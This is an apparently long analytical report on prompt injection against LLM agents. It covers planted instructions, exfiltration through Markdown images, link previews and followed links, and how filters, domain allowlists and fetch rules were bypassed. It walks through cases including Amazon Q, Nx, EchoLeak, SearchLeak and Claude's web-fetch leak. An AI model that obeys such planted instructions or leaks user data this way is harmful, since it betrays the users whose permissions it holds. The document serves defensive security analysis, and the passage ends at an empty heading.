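# Accidental Security Barriers in LLM Agents and Why Relying on Them Fails

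## How an agent works and what counts as an accidental barrier

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a browser, a shell or an email account. Agents use their user's permissions while reading web pages, files and messages written by strangers. Attackers exploit this by planting instructions in the material an agent will read. Many of these attacks fail, some because a developer built a mechanism to stop them and others because of an accidental barrier, which is a fault or gap that nobody put there for security. Examples include a syntax error, an interface that does not display images, and a model that cannot write a request in the form its software accepts. An accidental barrier protects the user at the time, but its future reliability is harder to judge and depends on where in the system it sits.

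### One request from start to finish

The model is one component of an agent. Another is the harness, the software that sends text to the model, reads its output and carries out the actions specified there. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's computer. Its running example is a user who asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. To extend the example, suppose that the only description of the architecture is on a public web page.

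The harness first assembles a prompt containing general instructions for the model, a list of the available tools and the arguments each one takes, a description of the folders the agent may write to, the current working directory, and, at the end, the user's sentence. Software converts the prompt into tokens, which are integers that stand for pieces of text in the model's vocabulary, and the model produces new tokens in response. The software then converts these back into text. The result is either a message for the user or a tool call, which is structured output that names a function for the harness to run and gives its arguments.

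In this case the first tool call asks for the web page. The tool rarely returns the page as a person would see it. According to *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools*, the harness of Anthropic's coding agent in October 2025 downloaded the page, converted its HTML into Markdown, a simpler text format, cut the result at 100 KB and passed it to a smaller model, which wrote a concise answer to the question. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documents a similar tool for developers that also extracts text from PDF files automatically. That tool does not run JavaScript, so a page that builds its content with scripts may arrive as little more than a title and a placeholder, as *Key Findings for Claude's Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted* records for one long tutorial.

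The harness appends the fetched text to the prompt and queries the model again. The model's next tool calls read the README file and then edit it. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Other software extracts the tool's name and arguments and performs the operation. If a required argument is missing, the harness can return an error message. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* says that Claude models will then retry two or three times with corrections before giving up.

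A gate may check the model's request before it runs. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents, formalizes this cycle. The harness turns the current context C into the model's input, x = Γ(C), and the model proposes an action, u = Π(x). The gate then evaluates the context and action together, P(C, u), and returns allow, review or block. An allowed action runs at once, while one marked for review waits for a human. Any result joins the context, and the cycle repeats. Such gates may cover only some of the tools. In Codex CLI, as Bolin points out, the sandbox applies to the built-in shell tool, while third-party tools have to enforce their own limits.

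The cycle ends when the model writes a message for the user and the interface displays it. Displaying the message can itself send information out. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) explains that when a browser shows a message with an embedded image, it contacts the server in the image's address.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Indirect prompt injection is an attack that plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page, file or email. Greshake and colleagues gave an early demonstration in 2023. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) identifies three parties: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults. The attacker controls part of the outside source and needs no access to the agent. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), a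 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a simple example. A recruiter's system uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it.

The attack works because the model has no separate channel for commands. David C's title compares it with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for ordinary data. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the engine never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no equivalent, because it predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, whoever wrote them. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) likewise explains that material from trusted and untrusted sources forms a single token sequence, and that the same layers of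 the network process all of it.

Harnesses mark the parts of a prompt with separators and role labels that show how much weight each part should carry. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these markings as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary, because the model may ignore them. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes the result as an inversion of trust. The developer's instructions should outrank the operator's, and the operator's should outrank the user's, with material from the environment last. But most agents feed tool outputs back into the context without marking how far to trust them, and the model may act on them as if they came from someone with authority.

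David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection was, and that designers should limit what a misled model can do. Microsoft takes a similar position. Every piece of text in a prompt influences the output, as intended, so Microsoft counts an injection as a vulnerability only when that influence has a security impact, such as an unintended action or exfiltration (sending private data to someone who should not have it).

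### What an attack needs in order to succeed

In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) treat an attack on an agent as a sequence of stages and note that getting text into the context does not by itself guarantee success. The pipeline above implies five conditions that an attack aimed at exfiltration must meet. For each condition, the table lists an unplanned fault that would prevent it from being met and a control that a developer might place at the same point.

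| What must happen | An unplanned fault that stops it | A control at the same point |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's text reaches the model | The page needs JavaScript, which the fetch tool does not run | A detector that blocks suspect content |
| The model follows the text | The model loses track of a long instruction | Training to disregard instructions in outside material |
| The model writes a valid tool call | The call lacks a required argument | Withholding sensitive tools while the agent reads outside material |
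| The system permits the action | A password has expired | A gate that asks the user for approval |
| The data gets out | The machine has no network connection | A block on images from unknown servers |

All five conditions have to hold, so the chance of success is the product p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅, where each factor is the probability of one step given that the earlier ones succeeded. If any factor is zero, the product is zero, however large the others are. Suppose a model follows planted instructions in 40 per cent of trials but never writes a call that the harness can parse, while every other step always succeeds. The attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker reaches the goal, is zero. If an update then makes the parser tolerant enough to accept the model's calls, the rate rises to 40 per cent, even though the model is exactly as easy to mislead as before.

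Some attacks need fewer steps. An attacker who wants a file deleted doesn't need to get data out, and one who wants a misleading summary needs only the first two conditions. Brodt and colleagues add that the attacker has no refusal to overcome if the planted instruction asks for something the model would do anyway.

Retries complicate the third step. Suppose a model garbles a particular call half the time, independently on each attempt. The probability that the first attempt and three retries all fail is then 1/16. The harness's error messages should lower that probability further, because they are meant to help the model correct itself. A malfunction that stops the model in a single trial may therefore only delay it when it can retry.

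### Boundaries, controls and accidents

A security boundary is a separation between parties with different levels of trust that a system's maker commits to enforce and to repair when it fails. Microsoft's *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows* lists the operating system's boundaries, gives the security goal of each, and states that Microsoft intends to fix reported violations that are severe enough. It also lists components that people commonly mistake for boundaries. Windows Server Containers, for example, keep the resources of different programs apart, but Microsoft does not offer them as protection between tenants who may be hostile to one another. By default, Microsoft does not consider a component a boundary unless the company has explicitly named it as one.

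An intended control is a mechanism built, documented and maintained to stop a class of attack. This wording follows the glossary of the American standards body NIST, which defines a *security control* as safeguards "prescribed" for a system and "designed" to protect it. Its entry for *security control and privacy control* includes the phrase "purposeful action". Neither definition requires the safeguard to be complete. Windows, for example, randomises the layout of memory so that attackers cannot predict where things are. This is an intended control because Microsoft built it for security, but it is not a boundary, and by default Microsoft issues no security update when someone finds a way around it.

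An accidental barrier is a behaviour that stops an attack although nobody designed or maintains it for that purpose. Industrial safety engineers would not call it a barrier. *Safety barriers* (Sklet, 2006) surveyed the term's use across industries and proposed reserving it for means "planned to prevent, control, or mitigate undesired events or accidents". For Sklet, "planned" implies that reducing risk is at least one of the purposes. Sklet also quotes a looser dictionary definition, which covers an obstruction "erected (or serving)" to bar the way and so includes accidental barriers, which nobody erected.

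Sklet's phrase "at least one of the purposes" helps classify mixed cases. A developer might leave images out of an interface to make it load faster, to protect users from tracking, or for both reasons. The omission is an intended control if protection was among the reasons and someone maintains it for that reason, but if speed was the only reason, any protection is accidental. The screen looks the same in either case, so classifying a barrier requires evidence about its design and upkeep as well as its behaviour.

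### Whether a barrier was intended and whether it is strong

Sklet separates the definition of a barrier from its performance, which has attributes such as effectiveness, reliability and robustness. Discussions of agents often confuse the two. People assume that a defence works because a vendor built it, or that somebody designed an obstacle because an attack has failed every time, but neither conclusion follows.

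Microsoft's distinction between probabilistic and deterministic defences gives a rough measure of a barrier's strength. A probabilistic defence makes an attack less likely to succeed but may miss some instances. A deterministic defence guarantees that a particular attack will fail, whatever the model outputs. Training a model to refuse planted instructions is an intended, probabilistic defence. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* (2025) reports that OpenAI calls deterministic guarantees against prompt injection "challenging". If an agent runs on a test machine that nobody has connected to a network, no planted text can make it send data over one. That barrier is accidental, but it is stronger than the trained refusal as long as the machine stays disconnected.

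Barriers can also be intended and strong, or accidental and weak. After an outside researcher reported that data could be exfiltrated through images, Microsoft added a deterministic block, which is an intended barrier and a strong one against that technique. A model that sometimes garbles its tool calls creates an accidental, weak barrier.

A barrier's strength also depends on the attacker. An adaptive attacker learns how a system resists and changes the attack, so a barrier that stops one version may not stop the next. David C expects attackers to refine their attempts this way and advises defenders to watch for failed tool calls, which may be early signs of an attack in progress. These failures are worth investigating even when they prevented all harm.

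Whether a barrier was intended matters mostly because it affects what happens to the barrier later. The test machine stays isolated until a colleague connects it to a network to download a software package. The colleague breaks no promise, and probably no automated test fails, because nobody had recorded that the isolation protected anything. Intended controls also lapse through neglect or error, but somebody is responsible for them and has a reason to treat their loss as a defect.

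### What different kinds of evidence can show

Incidents involve real attackers and released products. A case such as the one involving Amazon's coding assistant Q can show that luck once decided the outcome, but not how often this happens, because attempts that fail quietly seldom become public. Disclosures of product flaws describe the mechanism more precisely. They usually identify the component that displayed or fetched something, and often what the vendor changed afterwards, but each covers one product at one time.

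Experiments can show where attacks stop if researchers record more than the final outcome. Besides the attack success rate, some report a hijack rate, the share of trials in which the agent starts to follow the attacker's instructions, whether or not it finishes. A gap between the two rates suggests that something stops attacks late in the chain, which may be a deliberate control or an accidental barrier. *DefenseComposer* (2026) logs attack success separately from tool calls that change something outside the model, so partial executions remain visible. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) has a category for runs in which the model received the attacker's text but did not comply, even partially. This distinguishes those runs from ones in which the text never reached the model.

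Benchmark audits examine how scoring turns events into numbers. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), for instance, a check that raises an error counts as false. This is a sensible default, but when the check tests whether an attack succeeded, an error in the scoring code can produce the same verdict as successful resistance.

Comparisons across versions give the most direct evidence of whether a barrier lasts, but they are easy to misread. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan replayed recorded agent sessions on a different model, using an automated attacker trained against Claude models. The report warns that replay can produce unexpected behaviour and that comparisons between models need caution. An attack tuned to one model may fail on another only because of that tuning, and a new attack tuned to the second model might succeed.

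In some older failures in security and safety engineering, people came to depend over years on protection nobody had planned, and then lost it. Agents are too new to provide cases that long. The older cases can show how such dependence develops, but they involve other technologies, so they cannot be used to estimate a failure rate for agents.

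## Incidents in which an attack failed by luck

In July 2025, Amazon released a version of its coding assistant that contained an intruder's instructions to delete users' files and cloud resources. A syntax error kept the instructions from reaching the model. A month later, attackers who had compromised the Nx build tool tried to use the coding agents on their victims' machines, and most of those attempts failed too. Investigators attributed these failures to both deliberate safeguards and malfunctions.

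### Amazon Q Developer 1.84.0

The Amazon product was the Q Developer extension for Visual Studio Code, a code editor. Its marketplace page showed more than 964,000 installations, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025). Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, develops the extension in a public GitHub repository, where anyone can propose a change to the code by submitting a pull request.

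The intruder got in through the build system. CodeBuild, an AWS service that compiles and tests software automatically, holds a token for accessing the repository. In a bulletin on CodeBuild, AWS (2025) explained that the service could run a stranger's pull request in the same environment as the token, and that an intruder had used this to take the tokens for two AWS repositories. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) acknowledged that the token used in this attack was "inappropriately scoped". It let the intruder write to the extension's repository, whereas a token that could only read public code would have been of little use.

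Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* dates the next steps from public GitHub records. On 13 July the intruder stored the instructions in one file and changed the packaging script to fetch that file when AWS built a release. AWS published version 1.84.0, with the code inside, on the evening of 17 July (UTC). A day later AWS reverted the script change, with three reviewers, which was unusual for the project. The clean version, 1.85.0, came out early on 19 July, about 31 hours after 1.84.0. Press accounts differ on the dates, and Toulas (2025), in *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands*, puts the clean release on 24 July, which the GitHub timestamps contradict.

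The intruder's code was meant to start Q's command-line tool, an agent that can run shell commands, and pass it the instructions. Amazon's description in NVD's *CVE-2025-8217 Detail* (2025), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, calls the code "inert", but adds that it does run when the extension starts and that the syntax error prevents it from successfully calling the command-line tool. The attack therefore failed to meet the first of the five conditions, that the attacker's text reaches the model. Because the model never received the instructions, the incident gives no evidence about whether it would have obeyed them.

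This probably also explains why some reports conflict. The Stack, a technology news site, wrote that the faulty prompt "could be seen executing on customer endpoints", and Toulas mentions claims that the code ran without doing harm. Both accounts are consistent with a launcher that starts and then fails, although neither outlet names anyone who saw the code run.

According to the full record in GCVE (2025), another vulnerability database, Amazon rated the flaw's severity at 5.1 out of 10, with no impact on availability. The rating is fair for the file that AWS shipped, because the error remains in that published version. But it understates how serious the breach was, since the intruder intended the code to delete things and could have shipped a version without the error.

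### How AWS's account changed

AWS published its first bulletin on the evening of 23 July, almost five days after the clean release and hours after the first press report. In it, AWS wrote that someone had "attempted" an unapproved code modification and that the issue "did not affect any production services or end-users". A customer could reasonably have concluded that the change had never left the repository.

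AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* quotes an intermediate version of AWS's statement, in which AWS said it had found the intruder's commit through "deeper forensic analysis". CyberInsider quotes AWS's explanation that the code did not run because it was "incorrectly formatted". In the text of 25 July, AWS finally stated that the malicious code "was distributed with the extension" and that a syntax error had stopped it. AWS also told customers to remove every installation of 1.84.0, including copies that other developers had adapted, although its spokesperson had earlier described the update as "an added precaution".

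AWS maintained throughout that no customer had suffered damage, but its explanation changed. Its first statement gave no specific reason, and a reader would naturally assume that AWS had caught the intruder's change in time. Its last statement attributed the lack of damage to a mistake in the intruder's code. Some summaries don't reflect the later explanation. For example, the OECD's *Hacker Injects Destructive Commands into Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents, attributes the lack of damage to "safeguards".

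Corey Quinn, who writes the newsletter Last Week in AWS, doubted that AWS could know that no customer had lost anything. AWS could not see the disks of everyone who had installed the extension, where any trace of deletions would have been. Quinn wrote this before AWS mentioned the syntax error. That later explanation answers much of his objection, because if the call cannot succeed on any machine, nobody needs to check the disks. But the explanation relies on AWS's own inspection of the code.

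### Whether the error was deliberate

The first report was 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. According to its subheading, the commands "probably wouldn't have worked", and the intruder wanted to expose Amazon's "security theater". In another passage of the article, which SC Media quotes, the intruder claims to have planted "a wiper designed to be defective as a warning". The Stack calls the error "likely intentional" but gives no reason. Quinn calls the intruder "not exactly a reliable narrator".

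AWS's account and the intruder's are compatible, because AWS described a fault in the code and the intruder described a motive. The code itself can't show whether the syntax error was deliberate. The intruder told 404 Media that the code was defective before AWS had published any explanation, so the intruder knew or had guessed by 23 July that it did not work. This slightly supports the intruder's account, but the release was six days old by then, which is long enough to notice a failure and pass it off as a plan. The intruder's efforts at concealment don't settle the question either, because someone who only wanted to embarrass Amazon would still have needed Amazon to ship the code.

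The public record therefore supports only the conclusion that the code shipped, that it started on users' machines, and that an error stopped its call to the agent. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw on 30 July. The motive remains unknown.

If somebody included the error deliberately to stop the attack, it was not strictly an accidental barrier. Either way, customers' files survived because of the intruder's restraint or incompetence, and AWS controlled neither. As iTnews' *Code syntax error prevented hacked AWS AI dev extension from running* points out, the intruder could have used the same access to run destructive commands directly or install software that steals data.

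### The controls that had already failed

By the time the syntax error mattered, the attack had passed most of the places where AWS might have stopped it:

- The token had more permissions than the build service should have given it.
- CodeBuild ran code from strangers in an environment that held a credential.
- The change reached the main branch of the repository. Zenity Labs lists how this happened among its unsolved questions. Matt Moore, of the security company Chainguard, told The Stack that branch protections or mandatory signed commits might have prevented it, so this may be a control that was missing and not one that failed.
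- Automated tests missed the change, because the altered script fetched the instructions only in production builds.
- The release process included the code automatically. Lazzaro (2025), in *AI coding tools exploded in 2025*, adds that the compromised version passed Amazon's verification.

Approval prompts would not have helped either, because the intruder's code called the agent with them switched off, so no user would have had the chance to refuse. Those prompts also had gaps, as AWS acknowledged that October in *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025). Without the syntax error, the only remaining barriers would have been the chance that the model would refuse and any limits the user had put on the account the agent ran under.

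The code was detected, and AWS removed it about a day after release, before the press knew of it. AWS wrote in its first bulletin that it acted after security researchers reported a possible unapproved change to the code. A version without the error would still have had about a day to run.

AWS could repair the failed controls once it knew about them. It revoked the token, added protections to CodeBuild, and advised customers to stop automatically building pull requests from outsiders or to restrict builds to trusted users. The repairs took more than one attempt. AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) disclosed that filters meant to admit only trusted users had been too loose in four of AWS's own repositories, so an outsider could have gained administrative permissions. AWS could treat the loose filters as defects, but an intruder's writing code without a syntax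 error would not be a defect that anyone could report.

### The Nx compromise

Nx is a build tool that developers install through npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. On 26 August 2025 attackers used a stolen publishing token to release malicious versions of it. The malware collected passwords and access tokens with ordinary code. If the victim had a command-line agent from Anthropic, Google or Amazon, the malware also told the agent to list files likely to contain secrets. The agent received these instructions as though the user had typed them, so this was an attack through an agent and not an indirect prompt injection.

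*s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the cloud security company Wiz, gives the fullest account of what the agents did. Wiz collected leaked data from more than a thousand victims, about half of whom had at least one of the agents installed. The agents helped steal data in under a quarter of cases. The table sorts the reasons Wiz gives for the failures into intended controls and accidental barriers, as defined earlier.

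| What stopped the agent | How often | Kind of barrier |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused | Almost a quarter of Claude runs, similar behaviour in Amazon Q, fewer in Gemini | Intended control |
| The agent could not leave its working folder | Almost a quarter of Gemini runs | Intended control |
| The user had not yet approved the mode that skips permission prompts | Recurring with Claude, no figure | Intended control |
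| The account had no credit, or its credentials did not work | Recurring, no figure | Accidental barrier |
| The agent's connections to other tools had a faulty configuration | Recurring, no figure | Accidental barrier |
| The agent searched only Nx's own folder and listed 14 or 15 harmless files | "Many" runs, across all tools | Unclear |

The last row is unclear because the agent may have started in that folder and looked no further, or access restrictions may have kept it there.

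GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches public code for leaked credentials, found that of 366 systems where the malware had targeted an agent, only 95 wrote the file the attackers had requested. GitGuardian thought that many of the agents had refused, and called this "an unintentional but valuable security control". But model developers train their models to refuse requests that look like theft, so a refusal is an intended control even if nobody had this particular malware in mind. Refusals also do not seem common enough to explain most of the missing files. If a quarter of the 366 agents had refused, about 180 of the 271 failures would still have had other causes. This estimate is rough because GitGuardian and Wiz drew different samples (GitGuardian found an agent on 33 per cent of compromised systems, and Wiz on 50 per cent), but it suggests that counting every missing file as a refusal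 would greatly overstate how well the models resisted.

The same instructions also did not always produce the same result. In *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, McCarty (2025) replayed four successive versions of the attackers' instructions on an isolated Mac for the security company Safety. Claude refused the first version every time, while Gemini carried it out every time. With the second version, Gemini searched an empty folder on one run and found more than 400,000 files on another. Claude completed the third version in two runs out of ten, and Gemini never did, because it could not write outside its folder. A single failed run would have been weak evidence of protection. McCarty's results also differ from the field data in places. Wiz links the second version to refusals by victims' AI tools, but Claude completed it in McCarty's sandbox.

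The attackers revised the instructions during the attack. McCarty's timestamps put the second version about an hour and a half after the first, and the later ones about twenty minutes apart. McCarty concludes that the attackers were testing on live victims. Several of the changes made the attack less effective, which was also lucky for the victims, but an attacker who tested beforehand would not have repeated those mistakes.

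The agents' failures made little difference to most victims, because the malware's ordinary code had already taken their GitHub tokens. Wiz counted over 1,700 users whose secrets became public. The agents helped to expose about 20,000 files, but these contained fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets, compared with more than 2,000 in the whole leak. The attackers then used stolen tokens to publish over 6,700 private repositories.

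A different accident may have protected more people. The malware sent data out only if the victim had GitHub's command-line tool installed and the malware could use it to create a repository. Wiz believes that an unknown number of other users ran the malware, which collected their secrets into a file that never left the machine. The last of the five conditions was not met for these users because they happened not to have the tool or had not logged in to it.

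### Why these cases give no failure rate

Wiz's figures leave out those users because they cover only people whose data the malware uploaded. The share of agents that failed in that group may be higher or lower than among everyone who ran the malware. Any count of lucky escapes has the same gap.

The Amazon Q case became public because the intruder talked to a journalist. AWS had removed the code days earlier without issuing an advisory, and The Information's *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* reports that AWS spokespeople would not explain on the record why the company had waited. Some of the evidence, the intruder's GitHub account and repositories, was gone within days, according to a 2025 post on the blog mbgsec by Michael Bargury, the co-founder of the security company Zenity who reconstructed the timeline. Bargury also asked, in The Stack, whether AWS had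 silently fixed other intrusions. No public evidence shows that it had, but outsiders would not be able to tell.

Most of the people who explain these failures have a stake in the explanation. AWS benefits if customers believe its products did no harm, the intruder benefits from seeming to have intended none, and Wiz, GitGuardian, Safety and Zenity sell security products. Their findings can still be true, and where they overlap they mostly agree. For example, Wiz and GitGuardian both report that the agents in the Nx attack had a low success rate. But claims about motive, or about what would have happened otherwise, deserve less trust than timestamps and file counts.

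No error stopped a similar attack in 2026. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays an account of an attack on the coding agent Cline, in which an attacker planted an instruction in the title of a GitHub issue. An AI system that sorted incoming issues followed the instruction, and the attacker obtained a publishing token. As with Amazon Q, the intruder used a stolen token to put code into an official release. For eight hours, anyone who installed or updated Cline also received a second agent with full access to the machine, and the package was downloaded about 4,000 times before it was withdrawn.

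## Disclosures about how products display and fetch content

The syntax error in Amazon's extension stopped an attack before the model received any text. Other attacks reach the last of the five conditions, getting the data out. Whether they succeed can depend on how a product handles a web address the model has written. Some products automatically contact the server at that address, while others only display the address. Security researchers have published many flaws of this kind, usually after telling the vendor.

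### How displaying a message can send data out

Models usually write their answers in Markdown, which uses punctuation marks to turn words into headings, links or images. To display an image, the browser requests it from the server named in the image's address. That address can also contain extra text, which the server's owner can read in the server's log. If planted instructions have led the model to write private data into an image's address, the browser sends that data to the server when it requests the image, even if the server doesn't return one.

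| What the interface does with the address | When the outside server receives a request |
|---|---|
| Prints it as plain text | Never, unless the user copies it into a browser |
| Turns it into a clickable link | When the user clicks |
| Shows a preview of the linked page | When the message arrives |
| Loads it as an image | When the message appears on screen |

The same model output can therefore be harmless in one product and harmful in another. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* demonstrates this with OpenClaw, an agent that many people control through chat apps. Telegram fetches any linked page to show a preview, so in the default configuration OpenClaw's messages could leak data without anyone clicking a link. Turning previews off stopped the leak without any change to the model.

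PromptArmor, a security company, also invited readers to test their own pairings of agent and app. According to Rankiteo's *Telegram, Microsoft and Slack*, Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio was the pairing most often affected. OpenClaw was among the affected agents on Discord but was less vulnerable on WhatsApp. These results can't show how likely each pairing is to leak, because volunteers chose what to test.

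Some interfaces deliberately display plain text as a security control. The Embrace The Red security blog post *Google Cloud Vertex AI* reports that in 2023 Google apparently fixed a data leak through images in its Generative AI Studio by no longer turning links and images into HTML.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their organisation's email, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could email an employee instructions that Copilot would follow if it retrieved the message while answering a later question. Copilot would then send out confidential data from its context, without the employee clicking anything. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes the obstacles the researchers faced.

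Microsoft had deployed a classifier to keep planted instructions from reaching the model. It missed the email, which read like a message to the employee and never mentioned AI. Microsoft also had a filter that removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers. But in Markdown, a link's address can either directly follow the link's text or appear separately as a reference. The filter recognised only the first form, for both links and images.

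The next obstacle, Microsoft's content security policy, did stop the researchers' first attempt with an image. The policy lists the domains from which the browser may load images, and the attacker's server was not on the list. However, the list included Microsoft services that would fetch an outside address on request, so the browser could contact one of these services, which then contacted the attacker's server.

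The classifier, the filter and the list were all intended controls, but the filter could appear stronger than it was. Someone who tested only the common way of writing a link would have seen every attempt fail and might have concluded that Copilot blocked all outside links, when it blocked only those written that way.

SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, provided some protection that looks accidental. The researchers' first route past the list worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. Such invitations presumably exist to manage access to sites, not to stop Copilot from leaking data. The protection did little, because the researchers found a similar route through Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, that needed no invitation.

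Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory in June as CVE-2025-32711. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives the severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports that customers did not need to do anything. Ravia adds that Microsoft confirmed the flaw had affected no customers, but does not say which of the gaps Microsoft closed.

### Why lists and filters kept failing

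A year later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described a similar flaw in Copilot's enterprise search version. An attacker could exploit it if an employee clicked one link. Microsoft had a safeguard that turned any HTML in Copilot's answer into harmless text, but it ran only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image by then. As before, the last obstacle was Microsoft's list of approved domains, and an approved service, this time Bing, fetched the outside address. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it.

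The safeguard would have worked if the interface had waited for the complete answer before displaying anything. Developers can easily change that timing for reasons unrelated to security, such as making a product feel faster. Varonis does not report that Copilot's search ever waited, so this is not a known case of a barrier disappearing.

Lists of approved domains have failed at other companies for similar reasons. Simon Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* describes two examples. Salesforce's list still contained an expired domain, so researchers registered it and received the data themselves. The email app Superhuman allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms, which can store data contained in a request. Both lists were deliberate controls, but their safety depended on conditions outside the agent. Salesforce's list was safe only while a trusted party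 owned the domain, and Superhuman's only while no service on the Google domain could record data for an attacker. A domain can expire without any change to the agent, so testing the agent's code would not reveal the problem.

### Copilot Chat and Gemini

In October 2025 the security company Checkmarx reported leaks to Microsoft and Google. Its *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents* describes a demonstration in which Microsoft's Copilot Chat consulted a source the attacker controlled, then wrote an image address containing a secret key from the developer's machine. No picture appeared in the chat, but the attacker's server still received the request.

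An interface that does not seem to display images may still request them, in which case it offers no protection. A tester can find out only by checking the network traffic or the receiving server's log. SearchLeak could also mislead a tester who looked only at the screen, because the finished answer contained only text.

Microsoft closed the report on 4 November without a fix and told Checkmarx that the behaviour was not a security vulnerability. Its reasons were that the attack required several non-default actions by the user, that Copilot Chat displays warnings, and that the behaviour "does not reliably reproduce across environments". The last reason suggests that something stops the leak on some machines, but Microsoft did not say what, so it could be a control, a setting or an accident. Microsoft partly relied on this unidentified obstacle when it counted unreliable reproduction as a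 reason not to fix the flaw. The need for those user actions partly explains why it treated this report so differently from EchoLeak, which needed no unusual action from the user.

Google's Gemini deliberately blocks this path with a sanitiser that, according to Google's description quoted by Checkmarx, identifies images at external URLs and does not display them. This is a clear example of an intended control, because Google built it against this class of attack, documents it, and names EchoLeak as an attack it prevents.

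The sanitiser does not block links, so a user who clicks on one can still send data to an attacker. Google removes links that its Safe Browsing service has identified as malicious, but an attacker can register a new domain that the service has not yet flagged. Google closed Checkmarx's report about links after four days, with the status "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". Blocking every outside link would remove the risk but would make an assistant that answers questions from the web much less useful.

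The comparison was not a controlled experiment. Checkmarx demonstrated the image leak in Copilot Chat but relied on Google's description for Gemini's blocking of images. *The Trifecta* offers some independent support, since Tenable's researchers observed that Gemini filtered or restricted both images and links. They still found a way to exfiltrate a user's saved information and location through Gemini's browsing tool, because the tool sent its own requests and the filters applied only to what appeared in the answer. Google has since fixed the flaw.

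A control in one product does not protect a company's other products. Gemini's sanitiser, for example, did not stop Antigravity, Google's coding tool, from loading outside images. Antigravity displays images directly in its chat, and 0DIN's *Faking the Pipeline* describes a leak through one. Willison quotes another researcher who reported an image leak in Antigravity in November 2025 and said that Google had classified it as "intended behavior". Google's page for bug hunters also listed data exfiltration among Antigravity's known issues, which the company was working to fix.

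### Claude's web-fetching tool

A tool that opens web pages can leak data without displaying anything, because the request itself reaches the outside server. In *The Memory Heist* (July 2026), the developer Ayush Paul reported such a leak from Anthropic's Claude assistant, which keeps a summary of a user's past conversations and can search them. Paul's account is unusual because it also records two failed attempts before the successful one, the first stopped by an accidental barrier and the other by an intended one.

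Paul first asked Claude to open a test website, but the request failed because Cloudflare, a company that sits between many websites and their visitors, had added a robots.txt file to the site without his consent. Website owners use such files to ask automated visitors to stay away, so any protection for Claude's users was accidental. It was also weak, because a site's owner can change the file and, in a real attack, may be the attacker.

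Once that file was no longer blocking it, Claude opened the site. Paul then asked it to open an address containing his name on the same site, and the request failed again. Anthropic's own rule had stopped the request this time, though Paul first wondered whether Cloudflare was responsible again. The two failures looked much the same to the user.

The rule allowed Claude to open an address only if it appeared in the user's message, in search results, or as a link on a page that Claude had already fetched. *Claude API* (Willison, 2025) quotes Anthropic's documentation for the developer version of the tool, which describes that version's address restriction as a way to "minimize exfiltration risks". The rule was therefore an intended control. It was also deterministic for addresses that Claude had composed, which the software would always refuse.

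The rule left a gap by letting Claude follow links. It controlled where each address came from, but private data could still influence which permitted address Claude opened. Whoever writes a page decides what it links to, and a choice among n links can convey up to log₂ n bits. A series of choices can therefore convey a name, even though Claude never composes an address.

Paul found that simple planted instructions worked unreliably and that Claude treated several pretexts as suspicious before one succeeded. The successful version extracted Paul's name, home city and employer. Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, reports that Anthropic then prevented the tool from following links in pages it had fetched. This closed the path Paul had used but also removed a convenient way for Claude to browse. Anthropic paid no reward, saying it had already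 identified the problem internally.

Anthropic had warned developers in September 2025 that the tool carried "residual risk", and its documentation said the tool could fetch addresses found in earlier fetch results. When Willison tested the consumer version that month, it refused to fetch an address that Claude had constructed, and he concluded that nobody could use the tool to exfiltrate data. His test supported that conclusion for constructed addresses but did not cover links that Claude chose from a page. If the consumer version already followed such links, the exfiltration path that Paul reported ten months later already existed.

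### Protection that a new feature removes

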